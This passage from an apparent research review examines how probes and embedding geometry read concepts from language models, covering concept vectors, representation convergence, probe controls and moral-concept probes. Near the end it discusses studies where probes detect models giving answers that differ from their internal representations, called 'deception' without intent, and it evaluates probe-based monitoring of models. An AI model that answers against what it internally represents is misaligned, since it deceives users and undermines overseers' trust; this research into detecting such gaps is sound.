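BERT did no better than GloVe, so a correlation of this size is weak evidence that a language model has learned anything about animals or cities beyond which words occur together. Grand and colleagues mainly concluded that people's knowledge of words must include a good deal of knowledge about the world, because people also keep track of which words occur together. The method is unreliable for reading a particular fact, since it gets about one comparison in three wrong in a typical pairing.

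### Concepts from definitions

Projection starts from single words, and a word such as "bat" has several meanings. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving Meta's Llama 3 70B definitions instead of words. Each prompt gave some example descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the matching word, and ended with a new description and an arrow. The model's next word showed whether it had identified the concept. The team used the hidden state at the final arrow in the second-to-last layer as the concept's vector.

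The descriptions came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. The model named 79.5% of the objects correctly with one example in the prompt and 89.5% with 24, and more examples helped little. The team also tested false examples that paired the description being asked about with a random letter or an unrelated word. When the false example was the only one, the model copied it. As the team added correct examples about other objects, the model increasingly gave the right word instead, so it was not simply looking up the description in the prompt.

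Adding examples to the prompt also made the vectors more stable. To compare two sets of vectors, Xu and colleagues computed the similarity of every pair of concepts within each set and correlated the two lists of similarities. The correlation with the vectors from 120-example prompts was 0.80 for one-example prompts and 0.97 for 24-example prompts.

The team then compared the vectors with people's choices in an odd-one-out task. People see pictures of three things and pick the one least like the other two. To make the same choice from the vectors, the team found the most similar pair and picked the remaining thing. If "hammer" and "axe" have a similarity of 0.8 and each has 0.2 with "toad", the toad is the odd one out. Guessing matches a person's choice a third of the time. No method can come close to 100%, because people choose differently when shown the same three things. From how often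 people agreed, the team estimated a ceiling of 67.7%.

With 48 examples in the prompt, the Llama vectors matched 52.4% of people's choices, a little more than halfway from chance to the ceiling. The table compares them with FastText and with DeConf, which has a separate static vector for each meaning of a word. The similarity ratings cover 999 word pairs and distinguish similarity from association, such as that between a cup and coffee. For the last column, the team assigned each object to whichever of 23 categories had the nearest average vector.

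| Vectors | Correlation with similarity ratings | Odd one out | Right category |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 0.46 | 43.5% | 77.9% |
| DeConf | 0.51 | 49.7% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.78 | 52.4% | 90.6% |

DeConf scores within three points of Llama on the odd-one-out task, so much of Llama's advantage over FastText on that task may come from separating a word's different meanings. However, DeConf also uses WordNet's handmade links between words. On the similarity ratings, Llama does far better than both.

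All of the Llama vectors come from prompting the model to name something, so this counts as reading its knowledge without prompting only in the loosest sense.

The same goes, even more so, for the study's most impressive result, a median correlation of 0.82 when Xu and colleagues repeated the 52 pairings of Grand and colleagues. For each pairing, they gave the model the two extremes, such as an ant and a whale for size, and asked it to rate every other animal. They computed the direction by subtracting the ant's vector from the whale's, taking both from the rating prompt, where the vectors probably contain the rating that the model is about to give. The rise from 0.47 to 0.82 therefore reflects a different way of obtaining the vectors as well as a better model. We can't tell from it how well Llama's vectors would do if the model read the word "whale" in an ordinary sentence.

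### When the question changes the map

Changing the task tests stability more severely than changing the examples in a prompt. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*. They used three tasks to measure how similar people found 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. Dutch-speaking Belgians had listed the features of each thing, Americans had chosen which of two things was more like a third, and other Americans had rated the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. For each task, the team placed the 30 concepts in a three-dimensional map. They then rotated and rescaled one map to fit another and measured how much of the variation in one the other accounted for.

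The human maps agreed well despite the differences in task and language. The score was 0.96 between feature lists and choices, 0.84 between feature lists and ratings, and 0.72 between choices and ratings. The team also prompted GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, with the same three tasks. The maps from its feature lists and choices agreed at 0.72, but the map from its ratings accounted for less than half the variation in either of the others. Suresh and colleagues suggested that the model may have no stable core of concepts behind its behaviour.

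Their figures also suggest that GPT-3 may have been bad at turning similarity into a number from 1 to 7, rather than having unstable concepts. The map from its feature lists accounted for 78 to 89% of the variation in the three human maps, whereas the map from its ratings accounted for 14 to 51%. The team also tried vectors from GPT-3's hidden states, but reading these did not reveal a steadier structure behind the answers. The vectors agreed fairly well with the map from the feature lists (0.66), but generally agreed no better with the other maps than the prompted answers did.

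The choice of concepts probably raised the scores too. Tools and reptiles are so different that the gap between them dominates any map. If that gap accounted for 90% of the variation in each of two maps, and the maps agreed on nothing else, the score would still be about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A score of 0.84 may therefore be weak evidence that two maps agree on how a gecko relates to a salamander.

The study is now mainly of historical interest as evidence about language models. Xu and colleagues found much more stable vectors in a newer model, but they varied the examples and kept the task the same, so their result does not show whether Llama's concepts would stay the same across three different tasks.

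### Colour, brightness and touch

Llama's errors in the odd-one-out task were most frequent where people had based their choices on colour or texture. We would expect this if some knowledge is hard to get from text. Grand and colleagues point out that people may rarely write about some properties, or may describe them in such varied words that no clear pattern forms.

Xu and colleagues saw a similar gap in brain scans of three people who had looked at pictures of the same objects. The Llama vectors predicted activity in many visual areas. But in the early visual areas, vectors fitted directly to people's odd-one-out choices explained variation that the Llama vectors did not.

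In *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings*, Carter, Keller and Hoffman (2025) trained a small neural network to predict people's ratings of single properties from word2vec and BERT vectors. Brightness was hard to predict. For nouns originally chosen because brightness matters to them, such as "snow" and "charcoal", predictions from the larger version of BERT accounted for 60% of the variation in the ratings, and those from word2vec for 9%. For a broader list of words, the best result was 23%, and when the abstract words were left out of that list, no embedding exceeded 2%. Adding a hint to the text, as in "the color of charcoal", did not generally help.

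The best result for shape was 83%, but the ratings recorded how relevant shape is to a word's meaning, not what shape the thing has. A chair scores high and an advantage scores low, so separating words for things from words for ideas already accounts for much of the 83%. With concrete nouns alone, the best result fell to 72%. These results don't show that one could read a particular shape from the vectors, such as that a plate is round.

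The results on colour also depend on whether one tries to read the relations between colours or the colours of objects. Carter and colleagues cite earlier work in which the embeddings of colour words such as "yellow" were arranged roughly as colours are in human perception, and other work in which a classifier did poorly at predicting the colours of objects, for instance that bananas are yellow.

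Studies that ask models for ratings support the same conclusion, but they measure answers instead of embeddings. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that studied Llama, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 4,442 words using the same instructions given to people. For features such as pleasantness, gender and concreteness, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. For the senses and body movements, it was 0.35 and 0.57. Both models' correlations exceeded 0.90 for whether a word stands for something good or bad, but were only 0.38 and 0.58 for how much people experience a thing with their feet and legs.

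GPT-4 had also learned from images, and it improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features most closely tied to vision. For how easily people can picture a thing, for example, the correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.91. The team attributes this to the images, but the two models differ in many undisclosed ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the images. A poor rating also doesn't show that the information is missing from the hidden states, since a probe may be able to read information that the model fails to express on a rating scale. The embedding studies are more direct evidence that learning from text leaves gaps, though they mostly used older and smaller models.

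### Do different models arrive at the same arrangement?

A model's embeddings can also be compared with those of other models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from text and another from images. If the hypothesis is right, the geometry of a good model's embeddings reflects that shared model rather than the particular way its developers trained it.

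Researchers can't directly compare vectors from two models, because the vectors can differ in their number of entries and those entries have no common meaning. Instead, they give both models the same items, for example images to one and the matching captions to the other, and compare how the items relate to each other within each model.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at which items are close. For each of n items, one finds its k nearest neighbours in model A and in model B and counts how many the two lists share:

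overlap = (1 / nk) × Σᵢ (number of neighbours of item i that A and B share)

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of items. One subtracts the average vector in each model and makes a table of the dot products between all items, K_A for one model and K_B for the other. CKA is then the cosine between the two tables:

CKA = Σ K_A(i,j) · K_B(i,j) / √( Σ K_A(i,j)² · Σ K_B(i,j)² )

Suppose model A puts "whale" at (10, 1), "shark" at (10, −1), "hamster" at (−10, 1) and "mouse" at (−10, −1). Model B has the same layout except that 1.1 replaces 10. In both models, the nearest neighbour of "whale" is "shark" and that of "hamster" is "mouse", so the overlap for k = 1 is perfect. CKA is only 0.78, because the gap between sea and land animals shrinks from 20 in model A to 2.2 in model B. Conversely, two models that both separate tools widely from reptiles but agree on little else will have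 a high CKA and few shared neighbours.

Stretching a model's vectors can change both scores, even though a model with stretched vectors can give exactly the same answers, as the derivation with the matrix A showed. Rotating the vectors changes neither score.

### How much agreement arises by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can appear more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is that their vectors have more dimensions. In a simple example of how this affects CKA, two models independently assign each of n items a vector of d random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

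- An item's dot product with itself is about d in both tables. These n entries on the diagonal contribute n · d² to the top of the fraction.
- Dot products between different items are as often positive as negative, and since the two tables are unrelated, their products cancel out on average.
- In the bottom of the fraction, each table's squared entries add up to about n · d² on the diagonal and n² · d elsewhere.

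The expected score is therefore roughly

n · d² / (n · d² + n² · d) = d / (n + d)

For 1,024 items, the CKA between two sets of pure noise is about 0.43 when each vector has 768 numbers and about 0.89 when each has 8,192. Real hidden states vary along far fewer independent directions than they have entries, so their chance level is lower, but it still tends to rise as the vectors get longer. Neighbour overlap almost entirely avoids this problem because its chance level is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, whatever the length of the vectors. For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, that is about 1%.

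The number of layers also affects the reported score. Researchers seldom know which layers of two models correspond, so they usually compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is usually higher than the highest of 50.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items of one model, so that each caption is paired with the wrong image, and repeat the entire analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times to find the threshold c that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. They rescale a raw score s to (s − c) / (1 − c), or to zero if s is below c. For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

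They applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 images and their texts. Under the hypothesis, more capable language models should be more similar to vision models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 before the correction to 0.45 after it. For another global measure, based on the best rotation of one set of vectors onto the other, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that considers only short distances found no match after the correction, so the models matched in which items are neighbours but not in how close those neighbours are.

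Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that models converge on which items are near each other but not on their overall arrangement. This makes lists of nearest neighbours a safer basis for general claims about a model's concepts than distances or the overall layout of a map.

### The dispute over global agreement

Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the correction itself may have removed the global trend. The threshold c is based on the highest similarity among many layer pairs, which rises with the number of independent directions along which a model's vectors vary. If larger models have more of these directions, the correction lowers their scores more and can erase a real increase in similarity. In the first generation of Llama models, the correction changed the trend of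 CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from properties of the individual models.

When they chose the layer in advance, from the middle or end of the language model, and prepared the vectors as Huh and colleagues had, the correction did not reverse the trend. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The evidence supports no stronger conclusion, because the direction of the trend alone does not show that the models share one geometry.

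Shi and colleagues discuss *Back into Plato's Cave*, a 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues, in which the overlap between models' nearest neighbours collapsed on larger sets of items unless k, the number of neighbours compared, grew in proportion. Koepke and colleagues concluded that models share only a coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to a change of scale. Ten neighbours among a thousand pictures are the closest 1%, but among a million they are the closest 0.001%. Two models might both place a photograph of a spaniel among the dogs and still disagree about which of ten thousand dogs it most resembles. An overlap score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of items and neighbours used to compute it.

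Shi and colleagues also discuss a study by You and colleagues (2026), which looked for global agreement in spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the items. Every such tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models were these nearest-neighbour links, so the apparently global measure mostly repeated the local one.

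### From shared geometry to one model's knowledge

Language models could agree because they learn from much the same text. If word statistics determine the strongest components of the geometry, any two models that predict the same text well should share them. Shared text is a weaker explanation for agreement with vision models, although two of the five vision families that Gröger and colleagues tested were versions of CLIP, which learned from images together with their captions. For the other three, a likelier explanation is that photographs and text reflect the same world, so things that occur together in photographs also tend to occur together in sentences.

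Agreement between two models does not show what they have learned. If both have "rhinoceros" and "hippopotamus" as the nearest neighbours of "elephant", the reason could be size, habitat or frequent appearances in texts about safaris, and the overlap score would be the same. Shared mistakes, such as placing "whale" among the fish, raise the score as much as shared knowledge does. Human ratings are more informative because each scale concerns a named property, but they measure what people believe, which may also be false.

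Xu and colleagues also looked for a link between geometry and performance by comparing the concept vectors of dozens of other models with those of Llama 3 70B. Models whose geometry was more similar to Llama's tended to do better on a range of language and reasoning tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But models with more parameters and more training data also tended to be closer to Llama, and size and data could improve geometry and performance separately. A correlation across models cannot rule this out or show whether any one of them relies on its geometry to answer a question. Xu and colleagues caution that language models do not necessarily use these concept vectors when they generate ordinary text.

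## What trained probes can read, and how they can mislead

When two models both place two concepts close together, we still don't know which property makes them neighbours. With a probe, the researcher chooses the property and labels examples of it. Probes also suit abstract concepts such as ambition or fairness, for which good pairs of opposite words are hard to find.

### How researchers build a probe

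Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. To create labelled texts, they took 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from public-domain books as templates. For each template, GPT-4o wrote one text with the concept and one without it, both imitating the template's structure. Without this matching, a probe might succeed just by telling dialogue from description. In one ambition pair, Jake announces "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and Sarah posts "I need the followers to see this". GPT-4o then labelled every text again under a separate prompt, and the team kept only pairs in which the two texts received different labels, which left 11,854 texts for ambition.

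The next choice is which vector to read. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so a text of 20 tokens produces 20 token embeddings and 640 hidden states. The team tried every layer, using either the last token's vector, which can reflect the whole text, or the average over all tokens.

The probe itself is often a logistic regression, which converts a hidden state h into the probability that the text has the property:

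P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here y is 1 for texts with the property and 0 for the others. The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h, b is a constant, and σ is the same function that word2vec uses to get probabilities. With w = (2, −1), b = −1 and h = (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability is 0.82.

In the simplest form of training, each example changes the weights by

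step size × (y − P) × h

If the text has the property, y − P is 0.18 and w moves a little towards h. If it doesn't, y − P is −0.82 and w moves further in the opposite direction. When training starts from zero, w is therefore a weighted sum of the training texts' hidden states, with positive weights for texts that have the property and negative weights for the rest, so the probe's direction depends on both groups.

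The last step is to test the probe on texts that played no part in training. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained on 70% of the texts, used 10% for validation and tested on the remaining 20%. Accuracy on the training texts means little, because a linear probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones. How demanding the test is also depends on the texts. In this study the same model wrote all of them under the same instructions, and the researchers acknowledge that the accuracy may not carry over to other writing.

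Picking the layer with the best test score also inflates the result. On 16 test texts, half of them with the property, a probe that guesses at random gets 12 or more right about 4% of the time. If 16 such probes guess independently, the best one gets 12 or more right about 47% of the time. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real inflation is smaller, but it can matter when the test set is small.

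### Ambition in short passages and in stories

The ambition probe, applied to the last token in Llama 3 8B, was right 81% of the time at layer 1, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. It was right about half the time when applied to that token's embedding, before any layer had processed the text, as expected for a single token without its context.

Averaging the token embeddings of the whole passage gave 87%. This average ignores word order and uses none of the model's layers, so most of what the probe needed was already in the passage's vocabulary. Words such as "aim" probably helped. Using the last token's hidden state from the later layers gave about five percentage points more.

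For a harder test, the team generated 50 stories of 32 sentences, with ambition present only in the two sentences that link the paragraphs. They applied the probes at layer 13 after every word. The last-token probe's output, averaged over the stories, rose above 0.5 in the two sentences with ambition and fell below it elsewhere. A probe on the running average of all hidden states so far did not show this pattern, because the many unrelated words diluted the relevant ones.

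Abdelwahab and colleagues conclude that the model's processing goes beyond a bag of words, a representation that ignores word order. The experiment is weak evidence for this because it compares the last token's hidden state, which can mostly reflect the current sentence, with a running average over the whole story. A fairer baseline would average only the current sentence's token embeddings, since averaging had worked well on short texts like that. The team also proposes using such probes to monitor what a model is "thinking" about, since they take little compute. But the labels describe the text, so a high output for ambition shows only that the passage is about ambition, not that the model is thinking about it.

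### Probes for moral concepts

An earlier experiment tested whether embeddings rank situations by human wellbeing. It used text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors, and pairs of situations such as a toothbrush with soft bristles and one that hurts the gums. The researchers embedded both situations together in each order, subtracted one vector from the other, and found the strongest component of these differences across thousands of pairs. They used labels only to decide which end of the component was pleasant. This component alone identified the more pleasant situation in 73.7% of test pairs, close to the 74.6% of a BERT model trained on all the labelled examples. When they embedded each situation separately, the best result was 68.4%. These were the best scores among many combinations of model and prompt wording, so they somewhat overstate the method's accuracy.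 The component may also reflect little more than how positive the words are.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) asks whether a model has one direction for everything moral or several related ones. The study follows Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgement to six concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, a separate probe learned to distinguish moral sentences from matched neutral ones in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. All six probes reached 100% accuracy at some layer, but each had 2,049 parameters, only 64 training sentences and only 16 test sentences. A perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%, so the paper relies on the probes' weight vectors instead of their accuracy.

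A cosine of 1 between every pair of the six weight vectors would mean the model has a single moral direction, and a cosine of 0 would mean the six are unrelated. To interpret the values in between, Reblitz-Richardson trained six more probes on non-moral properties, including sentiment, tense and topic, and varied the neutral sentences.

| Probes | Neutral sentences | Mean cosine between weight vectors |
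|---|---|---|
| Six moral concerns | One matched to each example | 0.26 |
| Six non-moral properties | One matched to each example | 0.013 |
| Six non-moral properties | The same 40 for all six | 0.53 |

The last row shows how easily a shared direction can arise from the design. Suppose the average hidden states for two concepts are a and b, the average for the neutral sentences is n, and all three have length 1 and are at right angles. The direction for each concept is the difference from the neutral average, so

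(a − n) · (b − n) = n · n = 1

Both differences have length √2, so their cosine is 1/2, even though the concepts are unrelated. If each concept has its own neutral sentences and the two neutral averages are also at right angles, the cosine is 0. The moral probes had matched neutral sentences, so this effect does not explain their cosine of 0.26.

The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The weight vectors did not show this grouping. That is not strong evidence against the prediction, because there are only ten ways to split six concerns into two groups of three, so a perfect match would happen by chance one time in ten.

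Probes for moral dilemmas are harder to interpret. In one dilemma, a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, which sets care against authority. On average, the plane through the directions of the two relevant concerns accounted for about 12% of a dilemma direction's squared length, compared with 4% for planes through unrelated concerns. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as a sign that the model represents moral tension itself. The two figures support some overlap with the relevant concerns. But the dilemmas are brief stories and the single-concern sentences are plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson says this difference in style probably explains much of the remaining 88%.

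*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) compares probes with behaviour. This group is different from the Xu teams in the previous section. They used a benchmark with separate scenarios for duties, consequences, virtue, justice and commonsense morality, and trained a probe for each. The models received every scenario as a question with two options, so the method only loosely counts as reading without asking.

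The team scored how strongly the duty probe and the consequence probe disagreed about a scenario:

conflict = |p₁ − p₂| × min(c₁, c₂), where c = 2 × |p − 0.5|

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two probes' probabilities, and c measures how far each is from 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45 give only 0.045, because the second is close to 0.5. For scenarios in the top and bottom quarters of this score, the team asked the model the same question ten times and measured how much its choices varied.

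The models' answers did vary more on high-conflict scenarios. The correlation between conflict and variability was 0.36 for Mistral 7B, 0.29 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B, so conflict accounts for roughly 8 to 13% of the differences in variability. The team acknowledges that it did not control for difficulty, and a confusing scenario could cause both disagreement between the probes and variation in the answers. The probes also stayed confident on types of scenario where they were often wrong, so a confident disagreement may only mean that one of the probes does not suit the scenario.

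### When the probe learns the task itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from ELMo's hidden states. Such a probe might use information in the hidden state about whether the sentence uses a word as a verb. Or it might just identify the word as "walk" and output "verb", the label it memorized for "walk" in training (an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025).

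To measure the second ability, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 parts of speech, and the word kept that label in every sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe on these labels. They called this a control task, and defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
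|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network scores only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but 21.6 points higher on random labels. The larger network's accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, although the linear probe also memorized a great deal.

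Control tasks also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but it was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). On an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors, the probe still reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognize in the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors. A researcher who picks the layer with the highest probe accuracy may therefore be picking the one where memorizing is easiest.

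Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to choosing probes by selectivity. They argue that memorizing is part of knowing a language, since people also have to learn individual words. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at remembering. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. It replaced the usual classifier with a prompt, which its other tests had suggested was the method least prone to learning the task itself. The prompt still got 74.48% on random labels, less than 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. If the hidden states make words easy to recognize, they contribute to the control score too. Low selectivity is a good reason for caution, but it does not prove that the information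 is missing.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property, because a control task only tests for the shortcut that its random labels follow. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to test for a different shortcut, position. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well by reading only the position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the second control's by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so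 they read more than position.

Abdelwahab and colleagues used a weaker check. They shuffled the labels or randomized the embeddings in the training data, then tested the probe on the original texts. Accuracy fell to about 50%, which they take as evidence that the probes do not learn the concepts themselves. But any probe trained on random labels should score about 50% on the true ones, even if it can memorize all its training data. Hewitt and Liang avoid this problem by testing on the same random labels that the probe learned. The ambition study's smaller probes provide better evidence. They have only 40 weights, which leaves little room for memorizing thousands of texts, yet they scored 78% at layer 15 and 84% at layer 32.

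### When a surface cue does the work

A small probe can still rely on the wrong feature. If ambitious texts more often contain "aim" or "this year", a probe can learn that pattern from a few dozen numbers and apply it to new texts from the same source. It would pass a held-out test and have high selectivity while detecting vocabulary instead of ambition. Because vocabulary is part of how texts express ambition, the difference only appears in texts where the words and the ambition don't match, such as one about a man who never aimed at anything.

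Xu and colleagues initially argued that their probes were unlikely to rely on surface cues, because they transferred unevenly. In Llama 3.3 70B, the duty probe scored 67% on virtue scenarios, but the commonsense probe scored only 51% on justice. General cues should transfer about equally well everywhere. However, each part of the benchmark has its own sentence templates, and cues from those would transfer unevenly too. When the team later rephrased the scenarios without changing their meaning, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with the original ones. This result undercuts their main claim, and they now accept that the probes partly depend on the benchmark's wording.

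Reblitz-Richardson also computed directions from a second source of texts, 30 short scenarios that psychologists had validated, with five for each concern. This test used the larger OLMo-2 7B and took each direction as a difference between averages. Directions for the same concern from the two sources had cosines of 0.07 to 0.21, while directions for different concerns within the original source had an average cosine of 0.41. Five scenarios give a noisy direction, and comparing all concerns with the same neutral sentences raises the 0.41, for the reason derived above. Even so, the choice of texts appears to affect the direction at least as much as the choice of concern does.

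Moral sentences also tend to be more emotional than neutral ones, so the component that the six moral probes share could be emotional intensity. Reblitz-Richardson proposes testing this with emotional but non-moral sentences and matched neutral ones, but leaves the experiment for later.

### What a hidden state adds to the text

Even if a probe passes all these checks, Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic objection: a hidden state cannot contain more information about a property than the text it came from.

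They measure information in bits. The entropy H(T) is the average uncertainty about a label T, and is 1 bit for a yes/no label with even odds. The information that a representation R has about the label is the reduction in this uncertainty:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

A model computes R from the text S by a fixed procedure. Someone who has the text could run the model and obtain R, so R cannot reveal anything about the label that S does not:

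I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

If a network gives every text different vectors, one could in principle recover the text from its vectors, so the vectors contain as much information as the text. This holds even if the network is untrained, so the presence of information in the vectors doesn't show that the network has learned anything.

The name "Oslo" identifies a city with a fixed latitude, so the name already contains all the information about the latitude. Training the language model can't add to that information, but it can arrange the vectors so that a simple probe trained on the latitudes of some cities can predict those of others well.

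Pimentel and colleagues found that information can be present in a representation but hard for a probe to extract. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Their best probes reduced it to 0.23 bits using BERT's hidden states and 0.39 bits using static FastText vectors. In Turkish, FastText did better, with 0.23 bits left against BERT's 0.36. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In theory, BERT's hidden states can never contain less information than FastText's vectors, because the word can be recovered from its hidden state. The probes fell short because they had limited data.

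From this theory, they conclude that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, since it gives the closest estimate of the total information. But they point out that a perfect probe would reveal only facts about language, not the model. They recommend studying how easily the information can be extracted instead. They leave it to others to define this ease of extraction, and a 2020 theory of usable information is a possible candidate.

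Usable information replaces the best conceivable reader of a vector with the best reader from a chosen family V, such as all linear probes:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the lowest average uncertainty about T that any probe in V can reach when given the vector R, and H_V(T) is the lowest that any probe in V can reach without the vector.

Suppose four equally common sentences describe a film as "good", "bad", "not good" or "not bad". Let a be +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and let c be +1 without "not" and −1 with it. The sentence is favourable when a × c = 1. A logistic regression on the vector (a, c) can do no better on average than to give every sentence a 50% probability of being favourable, because "good" makes a sentence favourable without "not" and unfavourable with it. One bit of uncertainty remains, so the usable information is 0. If a layer adds a × c as a third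 entry, a linear probe can predict the answer with near certainty, and the usable information rises to 1 bit, although the total information was already 1 bit before the entry was added.

So processing can increase usable information, although it cannot increase total information, and probes can measure that increase. In the same example, replacing "good" with "bad" shifts the average of the token embeddings in the same direction whether or not "not" is present, so no linear probe on the average can get all four sentences right.

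The measure depends on the choice of V, and no choice is right for every purpose. Pimentel and colleagues mention a common argument that simple probes may reveal whether later parts of a system can easily exploit the information. A linear probe is a reasonable choice for a language model, since later layers also begin by multiplying hidden states by weights. It shows what information those layers could readily use, but not whether they use it.

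The amount of data a probe needs also matters. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe or to send the examples it learns from. Random labels for thousands of words should take many bits, since a probe has to learn them one by one, whereas labels that follow a regular pattern take few. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) instead defines information relative to a reader who has prior beliefs and limited data. In this framework, too, processing can increase the information.

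### Controls for a convincing probe study

None of the three concept studies from 2026 has every control that these objections call for:

- **Simpler vectors.** The same probe should also run on averaged token embeddings, static word embeddings and an untrained network, so that readers can see what the trained layers add.
- **A control task for the likely shortcut.** The random labels should follow words, positions or whatever else the probe might memorize, and the test should use the same labels.
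- **Matched counterexamples.** Each example needs its own counterpart of similar length, style and topic, because a shared set of neutral texts can create a common direction.
- **Rival concepts.** A probe for morality should not respond equally to emotional sentences without moral content.
- **New kinds of test texts.** These should include paraphrases, texts from another source and whole categories missing from training, like the continents that Barenholtz left out.
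- **Separate data for choices.** Researchers should choose the layer, the token and the probe's settings before they see the test results, and report how uncertain a score from a small test set is.
- **Stable directions.** If the claim concerns a weight vector, retraining on resampled texts should give nearly the same one. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, the average cosine with the original direction was above 0.8 for nearly all concerns in layers 6 to 15.

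Claiming that the model knows or uses the concept also requires comparing the probe's results with the model's answers to the same questions, testing a control direction without the relevant content, and checking whether removing the decoded feature changes the model's behaviour.

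## Reading and asking compared on the same questions

The most direct way to test whether reading adds anything to asking is to do both with one model on the same questions. If the probe gets more of them right, the model may contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. But the researchers may also have used poor prompts, or the probe may have learned something from its labels that isn't in the model.

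### Two routes to an answer

By 2023 several groups had found that probes judged factual claims slightly better than the models' own answers did, and some likened this to deception. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined individual cases where the probe and the model's answer disagreed to see whether that description fits. They used two older open models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three collections of questions: yes–no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and true or false factual claims (CREAK). Their probe was linear and took the last hidden state of the top layer as input.

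| Questions | Model | Asking | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

If a model gives 95% to a wrong answer and the probe gives 55% to the right one, the probe is correct but close to guessing. Liu and colleagues call this confabulation by the model. They use "deception", without implying intention, only for cases in which the model is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. Such cases were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many mistakes. Most other disagreements were either confabulation or what they call heterogeneity, in which the probe does better on some questions and the model on others.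 On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

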